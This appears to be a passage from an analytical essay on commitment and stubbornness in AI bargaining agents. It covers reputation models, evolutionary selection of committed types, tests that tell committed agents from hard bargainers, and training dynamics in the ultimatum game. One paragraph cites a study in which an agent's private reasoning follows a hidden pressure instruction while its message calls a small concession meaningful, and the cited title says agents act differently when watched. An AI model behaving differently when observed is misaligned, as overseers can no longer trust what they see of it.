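An *unresponsive* agent repeats its demand because its training gave it no reason to pay attention to the other side's moves. Unlike a committed agent, it would change course if it received the relevant facts in a form it could use. However, noticing and responding are separate abilities. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that language models worked out what the other side wanted early and accurately, but did not reliably get better deals as a result.

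### Why behavior may not settle the matter

An opponent sees an agent's offers and refusals, and several of these agents can make exactly the same ones. In *Bargaining under Almost Complete Information* (Basak, 2022), for example, two political leaders negotiate over a policy between 0 and 1. Public opinion favors one of them, and a deal is worth nothing to that leader if it gives up more than the voters tolerate.

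If the leaders are equally patient and opinion plays no part, they settle at 0.5. Suppose instead that the leader who wants a high number knows the voters will accept nothing below 0.6. That leader demands 0.6 every time, because anything less is worth nothing and the other leader has no reason to offer more.

Basak adds a small chance that each leader does not know which way opinion leans. A leader without the voters' support can then exaggerate how badly the voters would take a compromise, and the result is a war of attrition like Abreu and Gul's. By the definition above, the leader who holds out for 0.6 is not committed, since conceding would make that leader worse off. The same is true of the players with private limits in Basak's earlier model. The model with voters also allows more delay than Abreu and Gul's, since talks can last a long time however small the chance that a leader is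 uninformed, if the voters on one side are intolerant enough.

Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, extend the point to any committed plan. For each committed type, they construct a "twin", a player who can take any action and maximizes the sum of its payoffs, but whose only reasonable choice is to follow the same plan. If the plan repeats one action, such as always insisting on 7 dollars, giving the twin different payoffs is enough to make it follow the plan.

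A plan that reacts to the other player needs a more complex twin. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Its twin does not know its own payoffs and treats the other player's moves as clues to them. If the other player cooperates, the twin concludes that cooperating probably gives it a higher payoff, so it cooperates too.

In a supplement to the paper, Weinstein and Yildiz (2016) calculate how well one could tell the difference from outcomes. Let ε be the probability of committed types in the original model, and ε′ the slightly larger probability of unusual types in the model with twins. The predicted distributions of outcomes then differ by at most (ε′ − ε)/(1 − ε). If ε is 1 percent and ε′ is 1.1 percent, this is about one negotiation in a thousand. The bound can be made as small as one likes, because ε′ can be arbitrarily close to ε.

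The result covers only games with a fixed number of rounds, and it relies on players who do not know their own payoffs. In *Trust and Betrayals*, Pei (2020) instead studies sellers who know their costs and are all tempted to cut quality once a buyer trusts them. In the equilibria that are best for the seller, the seller's behavior changes over time, whereas the committed types in the standard models follow one rule. Weinstein and Yildiz also show that in some games reputations cannot form at all if payoffs must stay close to the original ones. So it helps to know an agent's payoffs, and a developer who chose the reward knows more about them than an opponent does. But training does not guarantee that the agent's choices maximize that reward.

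Another difficulty is that an agent may look committed for a long time and then give way. Wolitzky (2011), in *Indeterminacy of reputation effects in repeated games with contracts*, analyzes two players who can earn 1 each by cooperating, or sign a contract that divides the gains differently. If the only committed type insists on 1, both players get 1. Wolitzky then adds "soft" types that make the same demand but give way at random times. If there are nine soft types for each committed type and the discount rate is 0.05 a day, the last soft type gives way after about 46 days, when a payoff of 1 is worth only 0.1.

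An opponent who hopes to be facing a soft type may wait that long, so a flexible player gains almost nothing by imitating the tough type. Nearly any division is then possible, and either player could get anything between 0.1 and 1.9. The value of a reputation therefore depends both on whether truly committed agents exist and on how many apparently committed agents eventually yield.

### Weights, instructions and devices

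Commitment can come from the agent's *trained weights*, the parameters set during training. An opponent usually cannot inspect these, and would learn little from reading billions of numbers if it could. If the developer has published the weights, the opponent can run a copy and bargain with it beforehand. Otherwise it has to rely on the agent's past conduct, which is informative because the agent uses the same weights in many negotiations.

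Commitment can also come from an instruction by the agent's principal, the person or company it acts for. The same model may then refuse to move for one client and be flexible for another, and the opponent normally can't see either client's instruction. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) describes two agents dividing 100 dollars. One agent raises its offer from 5 dollars to 10 and calls this a meaningful step. In its private reasoning, it cites an instruction to keep up the pressure and concede gradually, and adds that any positive remainder is better than zero. A tester who could read that reasoning would immediately classify the agent as a hard bargainer, but the opponent sees only the message.

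Finally, commitment can come from a *device* that others can verify, such as the recorded bet of Schelling's house buyer, or a contract that imposes a penalty for accepting less. Dutta, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models commitment as a penalty for backing down. An agent with such a device may be flexible, and refuses because the penalty makes refusing its best reply. Of the three, only the device is designed for others to see. It also solves the problem of soft types imitating committed ones, because, as Wolitzky notes, nobody can imitate a type that proves what it is.

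Weaker evidence may not help. *Social Value of Public Information in Bargaining* (Basak, 2024) finds that better public information about the stronger bargainer lowers the two sides' combined welfare, unless it can change which side is stronger. Better information about the weaker bargainer has no effect on combined welfare.

### Four tests

Unlike an opponent, a tester can choose the agent's partner, set the payoffs and restart the agent from the same point as often as needed.

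A tester can pair the agent with a partner that offers 3 dollars in every round. The tester can then return to the same round and try offers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 dollars to find the lowest offer the agent would accept at that point.

*Varying the cost of delay.* Suppose the money shrinks by 2 percent after each round. Waiting one more round for 7 dollars, rather than taking 3 now, pays if the partner has at least a 1.5 percent chance of giving way in that round. If the money shrinks by 20 percent, the chance has to be at least about 19 percent. A hard bargainer should therefore settle much sooner, while a committed agent's floor should not change.

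The tester plots the lowest offer the agent will accept against the number of times its partner has refused. Some agents lower their demands as the rounds pass, whatever their partner does, so the tester should also compare what the agent will accept in the same round from a partner that has conceded and from one that hasn't.

*Stubborn* (Rachum, Nakar and Mirsky, 2023) is an early attempt at such a measurement. Two agents had to agree on one of two rewards, left or right, after each had seen its own imprecise estimate of both. If they agreed, each received the chosen reward's full value, and if not, both got nothing for that turn and tried again. The measure, written ζ<sub>*n*,*d*</sub>, is the probability that an agent still chooses left when it estimates that left is worth *d* points more than right and the agents have already disagreed for *n* turns.

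Rachum and colleagues trained a pair of agents with separate models for 5,000 generations and calculated ζ for a difference of 5 points. The longer the disagreement had lasted, the more likely an agent was to switch. The agents had learned to treat each other's insistence as a sign of which reward was better. The result comes from one pair with fully aligned incentives, so neither agent could gain at the other's expense, and it is weak evidence about bargaining over a surplus. But the measure also suits bargaining games, where a committed agent's ζ would stay close to 1 as *n* grows.

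Some measures of rigidity don't distinguish a committed agent from a hard bargainer. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fit an S-shaped curve to an agent's offers and calculate a Concession-Rigidity Index from its steepness. An agent that makes all its concessions in one burst scores close to 1, the most rigid value. If an agent never moves, the curve is flat and its steepness has no definite value.

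*A tester can tell the agent that its partner is committed.* This separates agents that hold out because they hope the partner will give way, or haven't noticed that it won't, from agents that hold out regardless. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar step. In it, 13 language models negotiated with a simulated partner whose price limit, urgency and stance the testers knew, and in one condition the testers told the models all three. GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, did worse than a calculated best strategy, and 98 percent of the gap came from failing to act well on this information. Incompetence can also cause this kind of failure, so the tester should check that the agent understands the choice.

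The table shows the expected results when the partner always offers 3 dollars. The last column adds a change in payoffs because the other tests are not enough on their own.

| Agent | Partner never moves | Delay costs more | Agent learns that partner is committed | Payoffs change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed to 7 | No deal | Still refuses | Still refuses | Still refuses |
| Hard bargainer | Accepts late | Accepts sooner | Accepts at once | Accepts |
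| Bluffer | Accepts after a "final" offer | Accepts sooner | Accepts at once | Accepts |
| Reservation price of 7 | No deal | Still refuses | Still refuses | Accepts once its costs are zero |
| Spiteful | No deal | Still refuses | Still refuses | Accepts if the partner also gets only 3 |
| Unresponsive | No deal | Still refuses | Accepts, if it can use the information | May accept |

### Two invented transcripts

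Ash and Birch are imaginary agents with no costs to cover. For ten rounds, each faces the partner that always offers 3 dollars, and the money shrinks by 2 percent after each round.

| Round | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Demands 8 | Demands 7 and says it is open to discussion |
| 3 | Demands 7 and calls this its final offer | Demands 7 |
| 4–9 | Demands 7 | Demands 7 |
| 10 | Accepts 3 | Demands 7, so there is no deal |

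Ash is a hard bargainer that bluffs. It sounds tougher than Birch, but only Ash gives way. The two would have looked equally committed if the test had stopped after nine rounds. Ash accepts in round 4 when the tester raises the penalty for delay to 20 percent a round, and it accepts immediately when the tester reveals that the partner will never concede.

Birch refuses in all these cases, but there are still several possible explanations. When the tester asks how likely the partner is to give way, Birch answers 1 percent, so it has noticed the partner's firmness. At those odds, holding out is worth 7 cents on average, while accepting is worth 3 dollars. When Birch chooses between 3 dollars and nothing, with no partner involved, it takes the money, so it understands what it gives up by refusing. It also refuses when the partner would also get only 3 dollars, which is evidence against spite.

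The tester then reads Birch's instructions and finds a line that forbids it to accept less than 7 dollars. When the tester removes that line, Birch accepts 3 dollars in the second round. Birch's commitment therefore came from its principal's instruction, and training only made it obey. If Birch had kept refusing without the line, the commitment would have been in its weights, at least for negotiations of up to ten rounds.

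## When selection keeps stubborn bargainers in a population

Suppose a few agents like Birch are in use, and developers copy whichever agents earn the most. Birch gets 7 dollars out of 10 from an agent that gives in, but nothing from another Birch, so agents like it do well only while they are rare. Selection can therefore keep such agents in a population without their taking it over.

### A population with two kinds of agent

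Agents meet in random pairs to divide a surplus of 1. Committed agents demand a share *d*, which is more than half. Responsive agents recognize at once what they are facing. They take the remaining 1 − *d* from a committed agent and split evenly with each other. Two committed agents get nothing. If a fraction *x* of the population is committed, the average payoffs are

committed: (1 − *x*)*d*

responsive: *x*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *x*)/2

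Committed agents therefore earn *d* − 1/2 − *x*/2 more than responsive agents. This lead shrinks as they spread and disappears when *x* = 2*d* − 1. Above that share, responsive agents earn more, so the committed share falls.

| Committed demand | Committed share of the population | Meetings that fail | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 20% | 4% | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 36% | 0.32 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 81% | 0.095 |

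The row for 0.8 matches the random equilibrium of Chicken, except that each agent always behaves the same way instead of randomizing, and only the population is mixed. If no agents were committed, each would get 0.5, but a single committed agent among them would get *d*, so commitment would spread.

Greedier agents also displace less greedy ones. Two committed agents that each demand more than half fail to agree, so each earns its own demand multiplied by the share of responsive agents. When 20 percent of agents demand 0.6 and the rest are responsive, a newcomer that demands 0.8 earns 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, while everyone else earns 0.48. Selection therefore favors the highest demand, and as demands approach the whole surplus, nearly every meeting ends without agreement.

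### Agents that insist on exactly half

The outcome changes if some agents insist on exactly half. These "fair" agents are also committed types, since they would refuse 0.4 even if that left them with nothing. They get half from each other and from responsive agents, so everyone earns 0.5 in a population of fair and responsive agents.

An agent that demands *d* can now make a deal only with responsive agents, so it earns more than 0.5 only if their share of the population is above 1/(2*d*). This threshold is five sixths for a demand of 0.6, five eighths for 0.8, and one half for the whole surplus. A majority of fair agents therefore keeps out every greedy demand, and their stubbornness also protects the responsive agents.

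*The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) develops the theory behind this example. When the size of the surplus is certain, selection favors obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and the only stable outcome is an even split. The stable populations have a majority of fair agents and a minority of responsive ones. They are only *neutrally* stable, meaning that no newcomer does better than the existing agents but some do equally well.

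The result depends on what happens when two responsive agents meet. If each waits to see the other's demand and then gives the best reply, neither has a demand to reply to. Ellingsen avoids this problem by assuming that responsive agents respond only to obstinate agents and not to each other, as Khan (2018) points out in *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining*.

Suppose instead that two responsive agents waste some of the surplus and get only 0.4 each. In the model with two kinds of agent, the share committed to 0.6 then rises from 20 percent to 33 percent, because responsive agents do worse with each other. Fair agents also gain an advantage, because they still get half from a responsive agent. Uncertainty about how two responsive agents would settle therefore favors stubborn agents, including moderate ones.

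Variation in the size of the surplus can have the opposite effect. Suppose the surplus is equally likely to be 4 or 16 dollars, and responsive agents can see which. Two agents that each insist on 5 dollars fail when the surplus is 4, so they average 2.50 dollars each. Two responsive agents average 5 dollars each. But an agent that insists on 15 dollars averages 7.50 against responsive agents, because it gets its demand whenever the surplus is 16.

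Ellingsen also finds that in sufficiently noisy environments, responsive agents survive alongside greedy obstinate ones, and some negotiations fail. In an earlier version of the paper, Ellingsen (1995) explains that "flexibility attracts greediness". The noise presumably has to be large, since Khan reports that some variation in the surplus leaves only fair agents in Ellingsen's model.

In Khan's own model, each agent chooses its demand by applying a rule to a sample of recent demands, rather than having a demand built in. The only restriction on the rules is that if everyone in the sample asked for a share *x*, the agent asks for either *x* or 1 − *x*. Khan proves that a mixture of such rules can be stable only if every agent keeps making the same demand. The only neutrally stable state is again the one where everyone asks for half. A tester watching this population would see only fixed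 demands, although every agent would respond if the others changed theirs.

### Breakdown and recovery

Neutral stability protects a population only weakly when new kinds of agent keep arriving. *How Robust is the Equal Split Norm?* (Dawid and Dermietzel, 2004) simulated 100 agents over 50,000 rounds. Each agent was either responsive or committed to one of eleven demands, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Agents occasionally copied a more successful agent's strategy, but in 1 percent of cases they adopted a random one instead. If two agents' demands added up to less than the whole surplus, they divided all of it in proportion to their demands.

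The population quickly settled on demands for half and stayed there when it had no responsive agents, but the even split repeatedly collapsed when responsive agents were included. In one run, almost all agents were fair until shortly before round 20,000, when responsive agents began to replace them. Outcomes didn't change at first, since fair and responsive agents get half from each other. Around round 23,000, a few agents appeared that demanded everything. They did well against the many responsive agents, spread, and wiped out both other kinds. Almost every negotiation then failed because no remaining agent would give way.

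Before recovering, the population passed through phases in which some agents demanded more than half and others demanded exactly the remainder. Responsive agents do well among such pairs, so they came back, and the greediest agents followed. This went on until a population of fair agents happened to form. The breakdown lasted almost 10,000 rounds in all.

The fair agents declined partly by chance, but also because almost any newcomer gives responsive agents a higher payoff than fair ones. A responsive agent gets 0.2 from an agent that insists on 0.8, while a fair agent gets nothing. A responsive agent gets 0.8 from an agent that settles for 0.2, while a fair agent gets about 0.71. So if a few unusual agents keep arriving, they gradually remove the fair majority that keeps greedy agents out.

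How agents copied each other also mattered. Dawid and Dermietzel had each updating agent look at a random group and copy its best performer. The table shows the average distance between agents' demands and one half, over 20 runs for each setting.

| When agents update | Copy the best of 5 | Copy the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All together, every 50 rounds | 0.219 | 0.033 |
| All together, every 5 rounds | 0.089 | 0.050 |
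| Separately, every 50 rounds on average | 0.156 | 0.083 |
| Separately, every 5 rounds on average | 0.131 | 0.041 |

When every agent copies the best of the whole population, the even split breaks down more often, but for much shorter periods. With updates every 50 rounds, the average payoff was 0.46 when agents copied the best of 100 and 0.297 when they copied the best of 5. A successful deal gives the two sides 0.5 on average, so about 8 percent of negotiations failed in the first case and 41 percent in the second.

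### When flexibility has a cost

Neither of these models includes a penalty for flexibility. In *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, Abreu and Sethi (2003) assume that rational players incur a payoff penalty because their behavior is more sophisticated. As in Abreu and Gul's model, players have to infer from behavior whether someone is committed. Abreu and Sethi show that a stable population must include committed types, however small the penalty. If everyone were flexible and split evenly, each would earn half minus the penalty. An agent that always asks for half would earn half without the penalty.

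Abreu and Sethi also find that stability restricts which committed types can exist together. For example, a type that demands 0.7 can persist only alongside a type that demands 0.3. When two flexible players both imitate the 0.7 type, the war of attrition leaves each with an expected 0.3. An agent that always asks for 0.3 gets that amount immediately and avoids the payoff penalty for being flexible. Such agents therefore spread until those that ask for 0.7 earn enough from meeting them to offset this advantage.

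A simplified version of their setting gives an idea of the numbers. Suppose that flexibility costs *c* per negotiation, that some agents are committed to a high demand *a* and others to 1 − *a*, and that flexible agents always imitate the high demand. Two agents with the low demand share what is left over equally. A flexible agent's only advantage over a low demander comes from meeting one, when it gets *a* instead of 1/2. Its only advantage over an agent committed to *a* is that it can eventually concede to one. Both advantages must equal *c*, which gives

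share of low demanders: *y* = *c* / (*a* − 1/2)

committed fraction of those who demand *a*: *z* = [*c* / ((1 − *y*)(1 − *a*))]<sup>(1 − *a*)/*a*</sup>

With a cost of 0.01, or 1 percent of the surplus, the balanced populations are as follows.

| The two committed demands | Committed to the high demand | Committed to the low demand | Flexible | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 and 0.48 | 3% | 50% | 47% | 0.49 |
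| 0.6 and 0.4 | 8% | 10% | 82% | 0.41 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 23% | 5% | 72% | 0.31 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 76% | 2.5% | 22% | 0.11 |

Abreu and Sethi (2001, working-paper version) describe the same pattern in their full model. Stable outcomes range from immediate agreement to the loss of the entire surplus, and committed types are most common at these two extremes. The argument implies that some committed agents will survive, but not how much of the surplus they will destroy.

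Reducing the penalty for flexibility lowers the number of committed agents only slowly. If the penalty falls a hundredfold, to 0.0001, the share committed to 0.7 drops from 23 to 3 percent, and the share committed to 0.9 drops only from 76 to 46 percent.

These populations are balanced only among the kinds of agent they already contain. Suppose an agent committed to demanding half enters the population with demands of 0.7 and 0.3. If flexible agents take its unfamiliar demand as a sign of commitment and give way, it earns about 0.39 and spreads. If they assume it is flexible and hold out, it earns much less. Beliefs about unexpected demands also allowed almost any outcome in Sanktjohanser's model.

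Fair agents in Dawid and Dermietzel's simulation would also benefit if flexibility reduced an agent's payoff. If 1 percent of the population insists on random demands, responsive agents earn only about 0.001 more per meeting than fair ones. A reduction larger than that would give fair agents the advantage, although chance could easily hide so small a difference among 100 agents.

### What flexibility costs a trained network

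A neural network of fixed size does roughly the same amount of computation for each word it produces, whether it is conceding or repeating a demand, so a trained agent does not necessarily need more computation to be flexible. Flexibility can cost more if the agent has to reason at length about its opponent and someone pays for that reasoning. If the extra reasoning costs one cent, *c* is 0.0001 when the surplus is 100 dollars, but 0.01 when it is one dollar.

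The cost of computation also has to affect selection. Training that rewards only the dollars an agent obtains does not include this cost, and a developer who compares agents over a few hundred negotiations may not notice a one-cent difference.

Mistakes are a more plausible reason for a responsive agent to do worse. It has to judge whether the other side is really committed, and clever opponents may fool it. If it gives up 0.2 to a bluffer in one negotiation out of twenty, it loses 0.01 on average, the same as the loss in the table. An agent that ignores what its opponent says cannot make this mistake.

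For some agents, though, commitment could be harder than flexibility. A language model has learned from human text how people respond to each other, and it may need extra training to keep to one demand despite good arguments against it. Abreu and Sethi's argument would then give no reason to expect commitment. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* counts a strategy's complexity across several kinds of interaction. By that measure, one general way of responding might be simpler than a separate fixed demand for every kind of deal. The analogy with Abreu and Sethi's model therefore holds only where flexibility lowers the score that selection uses.

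### Why others must be able to see the commitment

Committed agents survive for different reasons in these models. In Ellingsen's, opponents recognize them and accommodate their demands. In Abreu and Sethi's, flexible agents can imitate committed ones, so really being committed brings no advantage in bargaining. Committed agents survive there only because they avoid the payoff penalty for being flexible.

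In a large population where agents meet at random, a commitment that nobody can detect does not change how opponents behave. The committed agent can therefore earn no more than the best reply to the mix of opponents would earn. A flexible agent can make that reply too, and can change it later. Suppose nine opponents in ten insist on half and the tenth accepts anything. An agent secretly committed to demanding 0.8 then earns 0.08 on average, while one that asks for half earns 0.5.

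Committed agents can invade even if opponents sometimes fail to recognize them. Suppose that responsive agents in the model with two kinds of agent recognize a committed opponent with probability *v*, and otherwise ask for half, so that there is no deal. Committed agents who demand *d* can then invade only if *v* is above 1/(2*d*). This threshold is five sixths for a demand of 0.6 and five eighths for 0.8, the same as before, because an opponent that misses the commitment acts just like a fair agent. When *v* is 0.8, the share committed to 0.8 settles at 47 percent, compared with 60 percent under perfect recognition. If opponents recognize committed agents less than half the time, agents committed to any demand above half cannot invade.

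*On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour* (2003) similarly finds that the rules of a negotiation affect whether tough behavior survives selection. In the ultimatum game, where one player makes a single offer and the other accepts or rejects it, selection eliminates all tough behavior unless the proposer directly observes that the responder is committed to rejecting low offers. In a two-stage version of the demand game, however, tough behavior survives and can waste almost the entire surplus.

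### Selection on what agents want

Other economists let selection act on preferences instead of demands. Each agent chooses what it thinks best serves its aims, but those aims may differ from the payoffs that determine whether it spreads. *What to Maximize if You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2003) shows that in almost every game with finely adjustable choices, some distortion of an agent's aims raises its real payoff if others can see the distortion. A slight distortion barely hurts the agent directly, because a small change near the best choice makes almost no difference to its payoff. But the distortion also changes what the opponent does, which has a larger effect on the agent's payoff.

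In their worked example, two players each choose a level of activity, such as how much to produce. With convenient numbers, a player who chooses *x* while the other chooses *y* earns (19 − *x* − *y*/2)*x*. Two players who judge their payoffs correctly each choose 7.6 and earn about 57.8. If one of them overestimates the return on each unit by 1, that player chooses 8.13, the other drops to 7.47, and the overconfident player earns 58.0. Selection spreads this bias until everyone has it. Each player then earns only 56, but anyone who judged correctly again would earn even less.

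How much bias survives depends on how often players observe it in each other. If they observe it in half of their meetings, the population settles at a bias of about 0.5 instead of 1. If they observe it in one meeting out of ten, the population settles at 0.1, and if they never observe it, the bias disappears. Heifetz and colleagues note that Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, among others, reached the same conclusion about hidden preferences in related models.

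Claiming a bias doesn't work either, because opponents learn to ignore claims that carry no penalty. When agents can fake a bias but are penalized for it, they exaggerate. If the penalty is the square of the gap between an agent's real and displayed bias, the population in the example settles on a real bias of about 0.8 and a displayed bias of 1.0.

This is better evidence for hard bargainers than for committed types. The general proof covers small distortions in games where players can adjust their choices smoothly, whereas in the demand game a demand one cent too high prevents a deal. *The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004) applies the idea directly to bargaining. Under a certain class of bargaining rules, the population settles on moderate toughness when opponents can observe toughness and adjust to it.

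Past behavior may be too weak a signal to support such preferences. *Equilibrium Vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2006) studies a game in which one player can trust a second, and some players take costly revenge if the second cheats. Vengeful players can survive alongside ordinary ones, and both then gain from trust. But the second player must be able to perceive directly, if imperfectly, who is vengeful. Inferring this from the first player's move alone isn't enough. The model has another equilibrium in which no vengeful players remain, nobody trusts anyone, and nobody gains.

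### Copying, tournaments and markets

Selection among AI agents is less gradual than in most of these models because a developer can replace every copy of an agent overnight. An agent that demands 0.8 among 100 responsive ones earns 0.8 in each negotiation, but if all the others copy it, nobody earns anything. In Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations, random newcomers let the population recover from such mistakes, but a market in which a few companies supply all the agents may have fewer newcomers.

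Copies of one agent may also be able to recognize each other, which removes the limit of 2*d* − 1 on their share of the population. Suppose an agent insists on *d* against everyone except its own copies, with which it splits evenly. It earns *d* − 1/2 more on average than responsive agents however common it becomes, so it takes over completely, and every negotiation then succeeds. But if two companies each supply half the market with such agents, half of all negotiations fail because they pair agents from different companies.

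On the other hand, a company whose agents take part in most negotiations could have the same effect as a fair majority by making its agents insist on half. Greedy agents would then fail to spread because too few partners would accept less than half.

Tournaments add a different motive because they reward an agent's rank. Refusing an offer of 1 dollar out of 10 costs an agent 1 dollar and the other side 9. With fewer than ten entrants, the refusal lowers the rivals' average score by more than the agent's own. Konrad and Morath (2016) find that responders in small populations reject offers that would have made them better off, and that some beneficial trades fail even when the responder has no private information. An agent that wins a small tournament may therefore be a poor choice for a large market.

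Tournament agents also don't always yield to opponents they recognize as stubborn. ChargingBoul, for example, makes no large concessions to a Hardliner. If most responsive agents did the same, being recognized as stubborn would no longer help a committed agent.

In a market, the result depends on how buyers compare agents. When 60 percent of agents are committed to 0.8, committed and responsive agents both average 0.32 per negotiation. Responsive agents always reach a deal, so they also average 0.32 per deal. Committed agents sometimes fail to reach one, but get 0.8 when they do. Buyers who compare only completed deals would therefore prefer committed agents and push their share above 60 percent, although their owners would then earn less than owners of responsive agents.

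Some commitments are also hidden because buyers give their agents private instructions. An agent could reveal its commitment by showing the name of a well-known stubborn model, but a flexible agent might show the same name. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2019) studies agents that can mislead others about what they want, and finds that what remains stable depends on how much agents must give up to deceive.

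Finally, most of these models match agents at random, but in a market an agent can often look for another partner. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that theories of this kind are incomplete unless they account for how preferences affect who meets whom. A responsive agent that recognizes an opponent committed to 0.8 can take 0.2 or look for someone else. If the next partner is certain to split evenly, looking is worthwhile whenever the search reduces its payoff by less than 0.3. A committed agent that everyone can recognize would then make few deals, unless most of the alternatives were just as stubborn.

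## What ordinary training rewards in a bargaining agent

In the population models, an agent spreads or disappears but doesn't change. Most developers instead take one agent and adjust its parameters after every batch of negotiations. An agent trained this way can keep a stubborn habit that never benefited it, because its opponents stop testing the habit. This can happen even in a game with one offer and one reply.

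### One offer and one reply

In the ultimatum game, a proposer makes a single offer to divide a surplus, and a responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. In a simple version, the surplus is 1 and the proposer can make only two offers. An equal offer gives each side 0.5, and the responder always accepts it. A low offer gives the proposer 0.8 and the responder 0.2 if accepted. The proposer makes the low offer with probability *x*, and the responder accepts low offers with probability *y*.

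A low offer earns the proposer 0.8*y* on average, and an equal offer earns 0.5. A low offer therefore beats the proposer's average reward by (1 − *x*)(0.8*y* − 0.5), and the policy gradient multiplies this margin by the probability of a low offer:

proposer's push towards low offers = *x*(1 − *x*)(0.8*y* − 0.5)

The responder meets a low offer with probability *x*, and gets 0.2 by accepting it and nothing by refusing. Therefore

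responder's push towards accepting = 0.2*xy*(1 − *y*)

The proposer learns to make more low offers if the responder accepts more than 62.5 percent of them (*y* > 0.5/0.8 = 0.625), and fewer if the responder accepts less than that.

The responder's push towards accepting is never negative, because nothing in this game rewards a refusal. Training therefore cannot create the habit of refusing, so the habit has to be there from the start, for instance because a language model picked it up from human writing. But this push contains the factor *x*, so it fades as low offers become rare. If the proposer stops making low offers soon enough, the responder remains an agent that would refuse many of them, and it no longer loses anything by being one.

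### Two runs from the same start

Both agents learn at once, so the outcome depends on which learns faster. The responder moves towards accepting, and the proposer moves away from low offers while *y* is below 0.625. Each agent's speed depends on its *learning rate*, the number by which the training program multiplies a push before adding it to the agent's score.

Suppose the proposer starts by making low offers half the time and the responder starts by accepting 40 percent of them. The first pushes are −0.045 for the proposer and +0.024 for the responder. In one run the proposer has a learning rate of 1 and the responder 0.1, and in the other the rates are swapped.

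| Training steps | Fast proposer: low offers made | Fast proposer: low offers accepted | Fast responder: low offers made | Fast responder: low offers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| 100 | 8% | 42% | 52% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 44% | 95% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.07% | 46% | over 99% | over 99% |

The slow responder ends up with almost exactly 0.5 per negotiation, and the fast one with 0.2. The fast responder made no mistake at any step, but it learned to accept low offers before the proposer had learned to make higher ones. If the two learn equally fast, the share of low offers falls from 50 to 26 percent and then rises again, and the responder still ends up with 0.2.

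Under an exact policy gradient, even the slow responder's refusals eventually fade, because low offers die out so slowly that their small pushes toward acceptance keep adding up. The responder's acceptance rate would reach 62.5 percent after more than 250 million steps, when the proposer would be making about one low offer in six million. Replicator dynamics removes low offers much faster. From the same starting point, with proposers again adapting ten times as fast, acceptance settles at 42 percent. In that model, refusal survives permanently whenever proposers adapt more than about 1.7 times as fast as responders.

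A real training program uses a sample of negotiations, which makes the habit even harder to remove. At step 10,000 of the run with the fast proposer, 93 percent of batches of 100 negotiations would contain no low offers, so the responder would learn nothing about low offers from them. Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi caution that models like replicator dynamics average this randomness away, so they are better at showing the general trend than the course of any single run.

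Deliberate exploration has the opposite effect. If the program made the proposer try a low offer at least once in every hundred negotiations, the slow responder would pass 62.5 percent after about 16,000 steps, and low offers would then return. So whether a refusal habit outlasts training can depend on a setting the developer chose for some other reason.

### Why refusals survive some noise

Economists found this mechanism while trying to explain how people play the ultimatum game. Standard theory predicts that the responder accepts any positive amount and that the proposer therefore offers next to nothing. In experiments, people often offer half, and responders turn down low offers. In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) asked whether trial-and-error learning could produce this behavior even if players had no taste for fairness.

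In one simulation, a population of proposers and a population of responders divided 40 units. Each proposer had a fixed offer and each responder a minimum it would accept, and both populations followed replicator dynamics. When every strategy started out equally common, proposers ended up offering 9 units, a little over a fifth of the total. Most responders would have taken less, but enough of them insisted on 9 to make a lower offer unprofitable. Responders refused almost no offers, so an observer who looked only at the deal rate would have seen near-total agreement and could not have told what kept the offer at 9.

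This result could be an artifact of letting strategies die out completely, so Gale and colleagues added noise that kept reintroducing all of them. Noise among proposers brings back low offers, which makes refusals less common, while noise among responders keeps reintroducing refusals. When 10% of responders and 1% of proposers were adopting strategies at random, the usual offer was still 9. It was 7 when the rate was 1% for both groups, and it fell to 1, the smallest offer allowed, when responders were a hundred times less noisy than proposers.

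Gale and colleagues calculated the condition for a simplified version in which the proposer can offer an equal split of 4 units or a low offer that keeps 3 and gives the responder 1. When noise is slight, a state with almost no low offers can last only if responders are more than about 5.8 times as noisy as proposers. In that state, responders accept between 50 and 59 percent of low offers, but proposers would gain from making them only if responders accepted more than two thirds.

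Gale and colleagues expect responders' choices to be noisier than proposers' because responders have less at stake. A responder who wrongly refuses one unit loses one unit, but a proposer whose offer fails loses nearly everything. When the simulation made errors more common where they mattered less, the usual offer was 9 in all sixteen settings they report. They warn against reading much into the 9, because the usual offer changes with the kind of noise. For example, it is smaller if careless responders mostly accept small amounts.

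Their noise comes from agents that mistake one game for another and learn a strategy that belongs to the other game, and AI training has a rough counterpart. A neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so training on one task can shift how it behaves in another. The shift will be largest where the other task's rewards do the least to correct it. This is the case for a responder that hardly ever receives low offers, because its rewards then depend very little on how it answers them. The direction of the shift depends on what else the developer trains the responder to do. An agent trained to be agreeable elsewhere may stop refusing low offers, while one trained to reject bad terms may start refusing some.

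In the simulations, the outcome also depends on when training stops. Even in the settings where proposers eventually offered only 1, they first settled on 7 or 9 for some time. A developer who stopped training during that period would get responders that still turn down low offers.

### When the slower learner wins

Biologists describe a similar advantage for slow adapters. In *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) studied mutualism, in which two species both gain from a partnership but can divide the gains in different ways, and found that the species that evolves more slowly is likely to get the larger share. In a companion chapter, they compare slow evolution to having one's hands tied, which lets a species commit to a threat. The population is slow to give way even though no individual animal commits to anything.

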